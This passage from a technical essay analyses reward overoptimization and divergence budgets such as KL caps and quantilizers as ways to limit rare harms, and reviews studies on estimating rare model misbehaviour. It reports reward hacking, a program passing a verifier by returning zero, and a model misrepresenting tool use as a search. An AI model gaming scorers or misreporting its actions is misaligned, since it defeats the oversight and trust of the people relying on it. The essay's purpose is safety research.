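The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a separate scorer, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. Penalizing long answers changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not eliminate overoptimization.

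### How much room the training data buys

Gao and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. They found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs. A fraction p of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain in quality within a KL budget of K is at most

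σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part with K is the square-root limit that Mroueh proved for sub-Gaussian scores. The other part comes from counting the outputs in M comparisons. There are at most 2M, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The optimizer can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

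A useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The rule doesn't set the initial budget, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 13.3 nats if every output is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is.

The theorem also explains a limit on quality better than it explains a fall. If the scorer gave each output its expected quality given the comparisons, extra divergence would never lower average quality. So if average quality falls, the scorer must be rating some outputs higher than the comparisons justify.

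Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and small scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality that best-of-n reached grew with the square root of log M, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.992 for the smallest scorer. The R² was almost as high for growth with log M, at 0.990, but only 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Flipping about a third of the labels, as inconsistent human judges might, weakened the fit only slightly. These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the rule for setting K only indirectly. The experiments covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, not reinforcement learning.

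### Where the peak falls

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. Wahi gives the simplest exception, a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n never makes quality worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for methods such as best-of-n. Which shape occurs depends on how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the base distribution.

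| As selection gets stronger, quality | Among the lowest scorers, a higher score means | Among the highest scorers, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising | better outputs | better outputs |
| rises, then falls | better outputs | worse outputs |
| falls, then rises | worse outputs | better outputs |
| falls from the start | worse outputs | worse outputs |

They present a theorem that the quality of best-of-n output changes direction at most once as n grows, whatever the relationship between score and quality. The theorem is too strong, because its proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Suppose outputs are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output then rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and rises again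 to 63% at n = 1,000. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

Even for curves with a single peak, its position depends on where the scorer's flaw is. Suppose an output's true quality equals its score percentile, except that a fraction ε at the very top is worthless. The average quality of best-of-n is then

( n/(n+1) ) × (1 − ε)^(n+1),

which peaks when n is about 1/√ε.

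| Worthless share at the top | n at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Chance of a worthless output at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1.4 nats | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.6 nats | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.1% |

The scorers in the three rows are identical outside the top hundredth, yet the best divergence differs by a factor of four. The last row applies to the engineer with the verified pool if her one-in-a-million harmful outputs are the top scorers. Average quality then keeps improving until n reaches 1,000, by which point harm is 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Stopping at the peak of average quality therefore does not protect against a rare harm whose severity far exceeds the range of the quality scale.

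Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the peak, the setting at which more selection stops helping. It calculates this setting from a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true quality. They tested it on scorers with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger scorer, and it found the peak where there was one. Where scores disagree with true quality throughout, the best setting is no selection at all. Calibration requires a trusted measure of quality, such as an expensive reward model, and the engineer has no such measure for harm.

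### Twelve results at 7.3 nats

The clearest evidence against a universal threshold comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran best-of-n with four scorers on three sets of questions. They used the same base model, Phi-3-Mini, and the same n, 4,096, throughout, so the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 7.3 nats for all twelve combinations. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model, first for plain best-of-n and then for their version with random noise added to the scores.

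| Questions | Oasst scorer (1.4B) | Gemma scorer (2B) | Llama scorer (3B) | Armo scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −5.2 / +0.3 | −1.9 / +1.2 | +7.6 / +6.9 | +6.5 / +5.8 |
| Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | +2.5 / +2.3 | +5.5 / +4.2 | −12.7 / +1.9 | +8.4 / +3.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | −5.2 / +1.3 | +2.1 / +2.9 | +10.8 / +9.1 | +6.1 / +4.5 |

The Llama scorer produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. A developer who had tested it only on the two mathematics sets would have had good reason to trust it at 7.3 nats. The standard errors range from about 1 to 4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the loss of 12.7 points is more than four standard errors from zero.

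Noise removed all four losses and reduced seven of the eight gains. Adding noise makes the choice depend less on the score, which also brings the selected distribution closer to the base. A developer who doesn't know whether a scorer is reliable on a task might accept that trade, but one who knows the scorer is good would get worse results with noise.

### Training against a checker

Much recent training replaces the learned scorer with a verifiable reward. A program checks each answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some of these methods, such as DAPO, drop the KL penalty, and others keep it.

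Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model in this way, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised training on example answers reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but reduced performance on the benchmarks much more. The result may not hold everywhere, since CARE-RFT found that training without the penalty damaged factual accuracy.

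Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it strengthens answers the model already gives. For a reward of 0 or 1, they prove that among distributions that always succeed, the one closest to the base, measured by KL(Q‖P), is the base restricted to correct answers. Its divergence therefore depends only on how often the base model succeeds. It is 1.39 nats for a problem the model solves one time in four, and 6.91 nats for one it solves once in a thousand tries.

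A model trained to this ideal would be a quantilizer for each prompt, with q equal to the base model's success rate. It would also have the same distribution as the engineer's verified pool, so harmful answers that pass the check would be equally common in both. With a learned scorer, by contrast, a higher score is always possible. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest successful distribution, but their proof assumes conditions that a real network may not meet. Actual training could settle on a single correct answer, with a much larger divergence from the base model.

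### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what predicts how much a model forgets. In a small experiment, they trained a network to classify pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured on the digits, predicted how much it forgot about the clothes with an R² of 0.96, regardless of the training method. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed were much worse predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. When they trained the network on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

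The fit was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the R² as 0.96, but that is the result for the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured the same relationship across several language models, training methods and datasets, and found a correlation of only 0.52, which means a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation.

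All of these figures use KL(P‖Q), which is a poor limit on rare harms. It suits forgetting better because it averages over what the base model often does, and forgetting is the loss of those behaviors. In the small experiment, KL(Q‖P) did nearly as well, at 0.93. A model can keep all its old skills and still exploit a flaw in its scorer, so low forgetting is little evidence that a budget has prevented overoptimization.

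### Quantilizers in three games

The experiments above all concern average divergence or best-of-n. Carey tested quantilizers, which cap the density ratio, on the mountain car, hopping robot and pinball tasks. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed score and trained networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. Exact quantilizers at these cutoffs would have divergences of 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61 nats, respectively.

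Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests. Of the three tasks, only Pinball has a guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward is a penalty and can never be positive.

The number of demonstrations may be part of the reason. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball, and four games are very little for a network to learn from. In pinball, stricter selection didn't clearly raise the score Carey was selecting for, so the networks can't have reproduced the top games well.

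The hopping robot also departed from the theory by moving each joint by the average of the movements its network predicted, instead of picking one at random. If half the demonstrators would swing a joint forward and half would swing it back, the robot would hold it still, which none of them would do. An agent like this can take actions that never occur in the base distribution, so the cap of 1/q doesn't apply to it. Carey's simpler explanation for its success is that the demonstrations with the most forward lean also had the best hopping.

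## Can a budget be both safe and useful?

A safe and useful budget must be small enough to limit harm and large enough for the optimizer to find an output that is good enough for the task. Three numbers determine whether such a budget exists: the probability p of harm under the base distribution, the probability τ of harm that the engineer will tolerate after selection, and the probability s that an output drawn from the base distribution is good enough.

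Suppose the budget D is a limit on max-divergence, in nats. No output, and no set of outputs, can then become more than e^D times as likely as under the base distribution. The probability of harm after selection is therefore at most e^D × p, and keeping it at or below τ requires D ≤ ln(τ/p). The probability of a good-enough output is at most e^D × s, so the optimizer can succeed every time only if D ≥ ln(1/s). A budget that is both safe and useful must lie in the window

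ln(1/s) ≤ D ≤ ln(τ/p).

A budget can be both safe and useful only if p/s ≤ τ. The ratio p/s is the share of good-enough outputs that would be harmful if every harmful output were also good enough. The condition requires this worst-case share to be tolerable.

In the running example, p is one in a million. If the engineer tolerates a 0.1% probability of harm, the largest safe budget is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The table shows how the window depends on the task's difficulty.

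| Base probability of a good-enough output | Smallest useful budget | Largest safe budget | Best chance of success within the safe budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 nats | 6.91 nats | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 nats | 6.91 nats | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.72 nats | 6.91 nats | 1 in a million |

The second task barely fits within the budget. The third doesn't, and redrawing until a good-enough output appears doesn't help. That procedure samples only from the good-enough outputs, which takes the full 20.72 nats. Harmful outputs are a thousand times as common as good-enough ones here, so every good-enough output could be harmful.

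The lower end of the window also assumes that the score identifies good-enough outputs perfectly. If the score ranks many poor outputs above good-enough ones, the engineer will need a larger budget.

### The cost of reliable success

Using a looser divergence doesn't reduce the budget needed for reliable success. Suppose an optimizer always returns a good-enough output. Grouping outputs into good enough and not good enough can't increase a Rényi divergence of any order. The good-enough class has probability 1 under Q and s under P, so the divergence after grouping is ln(1/s) for every order. The original divergence is therefore at least ln(1/s), whether the budget limits KL, order 2 or the max-divergence.

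Sampling only from the good-enough outputs is a clean cut-off, so it attains this minimum at every order. Limiting the max-divergence instead of KL therefore doesn't reduce performance on a pass-or-fail task.

The next table shows what she would lose by relying on a looser divergence, assuming that one output in 1,000 is good enough and that she tolerates a 0.1% probability of harm.

| Divergence limited | Largest safe budget | Best chance of success within it | Base rate of harm at which reliable success would be safe |
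|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0059 nats | 0.6% | 1 in 10^3,003 |
| Order 2 | 0.69 nats | 3.3% | 1 in a billion |
| Max-divergence | 6.91 nats | 100% | 1 in a million |

An optimizer needs less KL divergence if it only has to succeed some of the time. A 50% chance of success on this task takes 2.8 nats of KL divergence and 6.2 nats of max-divergence. But 2.8 nats is still far above the largest safe KL budget.

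### When the aim is a high average score

The cap reduces usefulness if better outputs are always worth having. Suppose scores are normally distributed under the base distribution. The top thousandth of outputs then averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, while the best distribution with the same KL divergence averages 3.72. About half of the outputs from that best distribution are more than 1,000 times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

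To match that average, a quantilizer would have to keep only the top 1 in 3,750 outputs, which would raise its limit on harm from 0.1% to just under 0.4%. By contrast, if the harmful outputs are the top-scoring millionth, the KL optimizer returns one of them 15% of the time.

The cap sacrifices more of the average score, relative to a KL budget, when the score has a heavier tail. With an exponential score, a KL budget of 6.91 nats can raise the average by 9.2 standard deviations, compared with 6.9 for sampling from the top thousandth. With a heavy-tailed score, the KL optimizer's average can rise without limit. KL budgets therefore look most attractive when very high scores are relatively common, which is also when a scorer's largest errors could do the most damage.

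### Verification is selection too

The engineer's base distribution is already the result of selection, because the verifier has discarded some of the generator's outputs. Let v be the share of all outputs that pass, h the share of harmful outputs that pass, and p₀ the rate of harm before verification. The rate of harm among verified outputs is then

p = p₀ × h/v.

In the worst case, every harmful output passes the verifier, and the rate of harm rises by a factor of 1/v. If one output in ten passes, the verifier uses 3.3 bits of the budget and could raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to one in 100,000. Sampling from the top thousandth of the passing outputs, ranked by score, could then raise it to 1%.

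A demanding specification can make this worse. Suppose one honest program in 1,000 meets the specification, while one output in a million passes by exploiting a gap in it, as the program Tan found did by returning zero. About one verified program in 1,000 then exploits the gap. Tightening the specification without closing the gap would reject more honest programs and raise that share.

Verification lowers the rate of harm if harmful outputs pass less often than outputs in general. A verifier that passes 10% of all outputs but only 1% of harmful ones cuts the rate tenfold. To claim this benefit, the engineer must measure how often harmful outputs pass, which requires examples of them, or measure the rate of harm on verified outputs. The second measurement already includes the verifier's effect, so she shouldn't count the verifier's bits of selection again.

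Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* treats quantilizing as the same operation, with a score threshold as the test. The number of bits depends on how often samples from the base distribution pass it, so the same threshold might take 3 bits on an easy prompt and 20 on a hard one.

The engineer can keep both kinds of selection within one budget by counting draws from the generator. If she stops after 1,000 draws, even if none has passed both the verifier and the score threshold, the probability of returning a harmful output is at most 1,000 × p₀. She doesn't need to know either pass rate to calculate this bound. However, she will sometimes return nothing. If one output in 1,000 passes both tests, 1,000 draws will produce no passing output about 37% of the time.

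### How many clean samples it takes

The upper end of the window depends on p, the probability that a sample is harmful, which the engineer has to estimate. The chance that n independent samples are all harmless is (1−p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n samples without harm, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

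Showing that p is at most one in a million takes three million clean samples. A generator that meets this standard could easily fail the test. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, three million samples will include at least one harmful output 95% of the time. A clean run is more likely than not only if the true rate is below about one in 4.3 million.

The rule gives a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. Suppose the engineer checks three million outputs for ten kinds of harm and finds none. Adding the limits for the ten kinds gives ten in a million, but applying the rule once to all ten together limits the probability that an output contains any of them to one in a million.

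She can skip most of the inspections if she has already chosen her score. Her quantilizer could return only outputs in the top-scoring thousandth, which is about 3,000 of the three million. Finding no harm in those is enough to show that the quantilizer's probability of harm is at most 0.1%. Inspecting all three million is worthwhile if she wants a guarantee that covers every score she might use later. In both cases, she needs an inspection that reliably recognizes harm, even if it is too slow or expensive to use on every output.

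Even with large samples, developers of language models can't measure harms this rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last reply and having a new model write another. Automated graders then count the replies that show a given kind of misbehavior. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the harm in the running example is five times rarer than that.

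The method's median error for more common behaviors was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate after release was 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

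An error in p changes the limit on harm by the same factor. If the engineer's estimate were 21 times too low, as that one was, the top thousandth could be harmful 2.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. To allow for an error of this size, she would have to reduce her budget by ln 21, or about 3 nats.

### Estimating rarer harms

A developer can reach smaller probabilities by making harm more common in the sample and then correcting for it. If R is a modified model that produces more harmful outputs, the original rate of harm is

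p = E_R[ c(x) P(x)/R(x) ],

where c(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built R by changing the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling did.

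Many apparently safe models had a small chance of answering harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A base rate measured on one prompt may therefore be useless for another prompt with the same meaning.

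Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm. If the modified model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces, an ordinary-sized sample could miss it and make the estimate too low.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the differences between prompts by extrapolating from a small set of queries to a much bigger one. Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They use only the largest of these probabilities in the small set to forecast the largest in the bigger set.

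The forecast gives each query a score of −ln(−ln u), where u is its elicitation probability. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, three quarters of its size, and the method predicts the same proportional change each time the share of queries falls by another factor of ten. The predicted threshold is then 10^−4.5 for the top 0.01% and about 10^−3.4 for the top 0.001%.

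They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

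An engineer who handles many different tasks could use such a forecast to estimate p for the worst task she is likely to meet. A factor of ten is 2.3 nats, so she should subtract at least that much from her budget, and more if the forecast was from the less accurate group. The tests went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set and assumed that future queries come from the same distribution. Most also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers.

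Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to mildly bad behavior, one in ten of those to worse behavior, and so on, six steps reach one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They estimated these probabilities for an artificial distribution of prompts and warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of how close an output is to the event. Answer length provides one, but a flaw that is either present or absent has no intermediate levels to guide the search.

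### Changing the base

When the window is closed, the engineer can train the generator further to make good outputs more common. The task with s = 10^−9 would fit the budget if training raised s to one in 1,000 and left p at one in a million. But if training also raised p to one in 100,000, the largest safe budget would fall to 4.6 nats and the window would close again.

Training alone doesn't create room in the budget. If it selects outputs for high scores, the old limit on harm has to cover the training as well as the later selection. Raising s from one in a billion to one in 1,000 makes some outputs at least a million times as likely. A million times the old rate of harm is 1, so the old limit no longer rules out any rate of harm. The engineer gains only if she measures p again on the new generator and finds that it stayed low. By the running example's standard, that takes another three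 million clean samples.

Rates of misbehavior change between models. Of the 20 kinds that Williams and colleagues tracked, 11 became at least 1.5 times more or less common with GPT-5.4 than with the model before it. On average, their simulation predicted the rates about as well as assuming that nothing had changed, but it did better for most of the behaviors that had changed. The rates also varied over the life of a single model, often by more than they changed between models, so an estimate of p can become out of date without any new training. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

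### Rules for choosing q

If the engineer knows p and τ, the simplest rule is q = p/τ, which uses the whole safe budget. If she can measure harm and score in the same units, she doesn't need a tolerance and can choose the q that maximizes the average score minus h/q, where h is the average harm under the base. With normally distributed scores, keeping the top thousandth is best if a one-in-a-million harm is as bad as losing 277 standard deviations of score. If the harm is ten times as bad, keeping about the top 1 in 120 is best.

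Jeremy Gillen's *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) objects that people know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen would instead choose q based on how reliable the score is, which developers can test on held-out examples. If the score differs from true value by at most k on average under the base distribution, it differs by at most k/q on average after quantilizing. The best q balances a higher score against a larger possible error.

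Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest when q = √(2k). For k = 0.001, q is 4.5% and the guaranteed value is 0.955. If the average error were 100 times smaller, q would be 0.45%. A scorer that is 100 times more accurate justifies selection that is only ten times stricter.

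Gillen uses a more detailed model, in which the agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a limit on how badly that distribution predicts the true one. The best policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes discards the very top of the ranking because the value estimates there are too noisy.

This approach suits ordinary scoring errors better than rare catastrophes. When errors are scored from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million harm adds at most a millionth to the average, which is too little to detect in a test with a few thousand examples. If the true loss is far greater than the scale allows, the calculation leaves most of it out. Gillen concedes that any such limit will reduce what the agent can do, and that people will be tempted to bypass it.

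In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data to set the cap. The user specifies a tolerated average loss and supplies a safe policy, an optimized policy and a sample of the safe policy's actions with their losses. To build the combined policy, they take the smaller of each action's probability under the optimized policy and β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescale these values to sum to one. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the optimized one.

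The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each step it reweights the recorded losses by the density ratio to estimate the average loss of the combined policy. The estimate includes one imaginary observation with the largest possible loss and the largest weight, to allow for the next outcome. The algorithm stops raising β before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays within the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one observation were replaced.

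This can allow a larger cap than the rule q = p/τ when the recorded harms are mostly among actions the optimizer avoids, because that rule assumes all harm comes from actions the optimizer favors. Strict tolerances still require a lot of data. With a cap of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1%, the imaginary observation alone exceeds the tolerance if there are fewer than about a million real ones.

The published experiments used much looser tolerances. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles designing biological molecules. The loss was the share of sequences that broke the problem's constraints, which rose above 80% without control. Tolerances somewhat above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee is an average over contexts, so it could hold even if harm were much more common in one kind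 of task, and the user may have to recalibrate β when the mix of tasks changes.

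## Do budgets hold over many decisions?

A limit on divergence that is safe for one output can be far too loose for a long text or a series of decisions, because divergences add up. How fast the risk of harm grows depends on whether each decision can do harm on its own or only in combination with others.

### The chain rule

The probability of a text y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log density ratio is a sum:

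ln( Q(y)/P(y) ) = Σ ln( Q(y_t | y_<t) / P(y_t | y_<t) ),

where y_t is token number t and y_<t is everything before it. Now average both sides under Q. The left-hand side becomes the KL divergence for the whole text. On the right, once the beginning y_<t is fixed, the average over the next token is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. So

KL(Q‖P) = Σ E_Q[ KL divergence at token t ].

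Divergence adds up across tokens by the chain rule. If it is 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens has a divergence of 20 nats, well above the 13.82 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million harm certain.

An optimizer can do this with only a small divergence at each token. Suppose that at each of 2,000 tokens the generator continues toward a harmful program with probability 99.31% and otherwise turns toward a harmless one. The generator then completes the harmful program about once in a million tries. An optimizer that always continues toward the harmful program completes it every time, with a divergence of only 0.007 nats per token.

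### Budgets per token, per answer and per deployment

A hard cap on every token is stricter than a cap on the whole answer that allows the same total. If a harm depends on one particular token with a base probability of one in a million, a cap of 0.01 nats on that token limits the probability of harm to 0.16%. With only a 20-nat budget for the whole answer, an optimizer could use all of it on that token. The silent teacher trained by Cohen and colleagues similarly used much of its 20 nats on its first few empty messages. But a per-token cap limits the total for the answer only if the length is also fixed, and an optimizer can often write a longer answer.

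*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) starts with a budget for the whole answer and divides it among the tokens. The method generates text from a large model that may have memorized copyrighted books, while staying close to a small "safe" model trained on openly licensed text. At each token, it uses the distribution closest to the large model's that stays within the current KL allowance from the safe model. The allowance grows at a constant rate, and any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like something the large model has memorized, the allowance starts below zero, so the answer has to follow the safe model at first.

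Carrying unused allowance over to later tokens worked better than either a fixed cap on each token or making the whole budget available at the start. In the latter case, the text follows the large model until the budget runs out, and copying tended to start early in an answer, when the budget would still be mostly unused. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, settings that removed at least 75% of the extra copying reached 53% factual accuracy, compared with 9% for the safe model alone.

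He and colleagues tried budgets of 0.1 to 20 per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, which gives totals of 20 to 4,000 for the longest answers. Even the smallest of these totals could allow a one-in-a-million harm to become certain. Budgets of this size can still rule out a long copied passage, because such a passage can be extremely unlikely under the safe model.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) splits a KL budget differently. It trains robots in simulation against an adversary that makes the physics less favorable. One part of the budget, κ, limits how far the adversary can shift the choice among simulators that differ in properties such as mass and friction. The other part, ε, limits how far the adversary can shift what happens next within a simulation, and κ + ε must not exceed a total B. In tests on a simulated walking robot,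 removing either part of the adversary made the trained robot less robust. The budget limits how much the world can differ from the simulation but does not limit the robot's own behavior. Because the algorithm applies ε at every step, the divergence over a run of T steps can reach κ + Tε by the chain rule.

The engineer with the verified pool also needs a budget for her whole deployment. Suppose she uses 1,000 outputs, each from the top-scoring thousandth. Each has up to a 0.1% probability of being harmful, so the probability that at least one is harmful could be 63%. Without selection, it would be 0.1%. If 0.1% is the most she will tolerate for the whole deployment, she cannot select. With 100 outputs, she could make each one up to ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

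### Twenty choices in a row

That calculation adds up the risks of outputs that are each harmful or harmless on their own. The risk can grow much faster when harm comes from a combination of choices. When MIRI announced the quantilizer, it warned that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

Suppose an agent makes twenty decisions about a company's cash. In each decision, people in its position would pay a certain supplier in advance with probability 0.1. One advance is harmless, but twenty in a row would bankrupt the company. If people make each decision independently, they make all twenty advances with probability 10^−20. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each decision instead, using a score that slightly favors the advance, it pays in advance every time and is certain to bankrupt the company.

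Each choice became at most ten times as likely, but the joint plan became 10^20 times as likely. For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, six such choices raise the upper bound on its probability to 10^6 × 10^-6 = 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the harm.

The engineer can avoid this by treating the whole plan as one output. She draws complete plans of twenty choices from the base distribution, scores each one and samples from the top tenth. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely, but selection is much weaker. To select at each step and keep the joint factor within 1,000, she must set q to about 0.71, which means discarding only the worst 29% of the options each time.

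### When the costs can be added

Caps on separate choices are enough if the total harm is a sum of costs, one per step, and earlier choices can't make later steps more dangerous. Let c_t be the cost at step t and h the history before it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no option more than ten times as likely as the base would after the same history, so

E_Q[ c_t | h ] ≤ 10 × E_P[ c_t | h ].

Suppose the expected cost of letting the base make the choice at step t is at most b_t, *whatever the earlier choices were*. Averaging over histories and adding up the steps then gives

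E_Q[ total cost ] ≤ 10 × ( b_1 + b_2 + … + b_20 ).

If every b_t is one in a million, the expected number of harms over twenty steps is at most 0.0002, ten times the limit for the base distribution.

The independence assumption that separates the two cases is the condition on histories. It allows the costs to be statistically dependent on one another, but it requires more than that they add up. The bankruptcy can also be written as a sum, with a cost of zero for the first nineteen steps and the whole loss at the twentieth. But the first nineteen choices moved the company into a situation where ordinary behavior is dangerous. After nineteen advances, a base that makes the last decision has a 10% chance of causing bankruptcy, compared with 10^−20 when the sequence began.

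A base rate measured on the base's own runs therefore doesn't establish the condition, because those runs almost never reach such situations. The engineer could test it more directly by letting the optimizer run up to some step, handing the next choice to the base generator, and counting how often that choice does harm. The optimizer's total harm is at most ten times the sum, over all steps, of the average harm found this way.

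### Quantilal control

An agent that plans ahead can also consider the situations its choices lead to. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes. These environments have a finite number of states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows these probabilities and follows a policy π. A reference policy σ serves as the base distribution.

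The score adds up a reward for each state the agent visits, usually with less weight on later steps. The hidden penalty must also add up a nonnegative amount for each state, using the same weights. The agent knows only that these amounts average at most 1 under the reference policy. It chooses the policy that maximizes the worst-case value of reward minus η times the penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters.

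As with an ordinary quantilizer, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state that π makes most overrepresented. The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

average reward − η × ( largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) ),

where Z_π(s) is the weighted share of time that π spends in state s. This ratio compares visits to states instead of whole histories.

In the cash example, suppose the state records only whether the agent has just paid in advance. Always paying in advance makes that state ten times as common, however many decisions there are, so the penalty term stays at 10η. If the state also records the number of consecutive advances, the state "twenty in a row" becomes 10^20 times as common, and the agent will avoid it for any realistic η. Without that count, no penalty on states can represent the bankruptcy, so the method solves the problem of joint plans only if the state includes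 everything the harm depends on.

The best policies are called quantilal policies. As with ordinary optimal policies, there is always one that depends only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before it. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random, since spreading visits over several states keeps the largest ratio down. It also can't simply sample from the top fraction of states, because the environment limits which combinations of visits are possible.

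The calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a number t. The program maximizes average reward minus ηt, while requiring that the visits fit the environment's transition probabilities and that the agent visit no state more than t times as often as it would under σ. Kosoy first showed how to approximate a quantilal policy to any accuracy in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that an exact solution can also be found in polynomial time.

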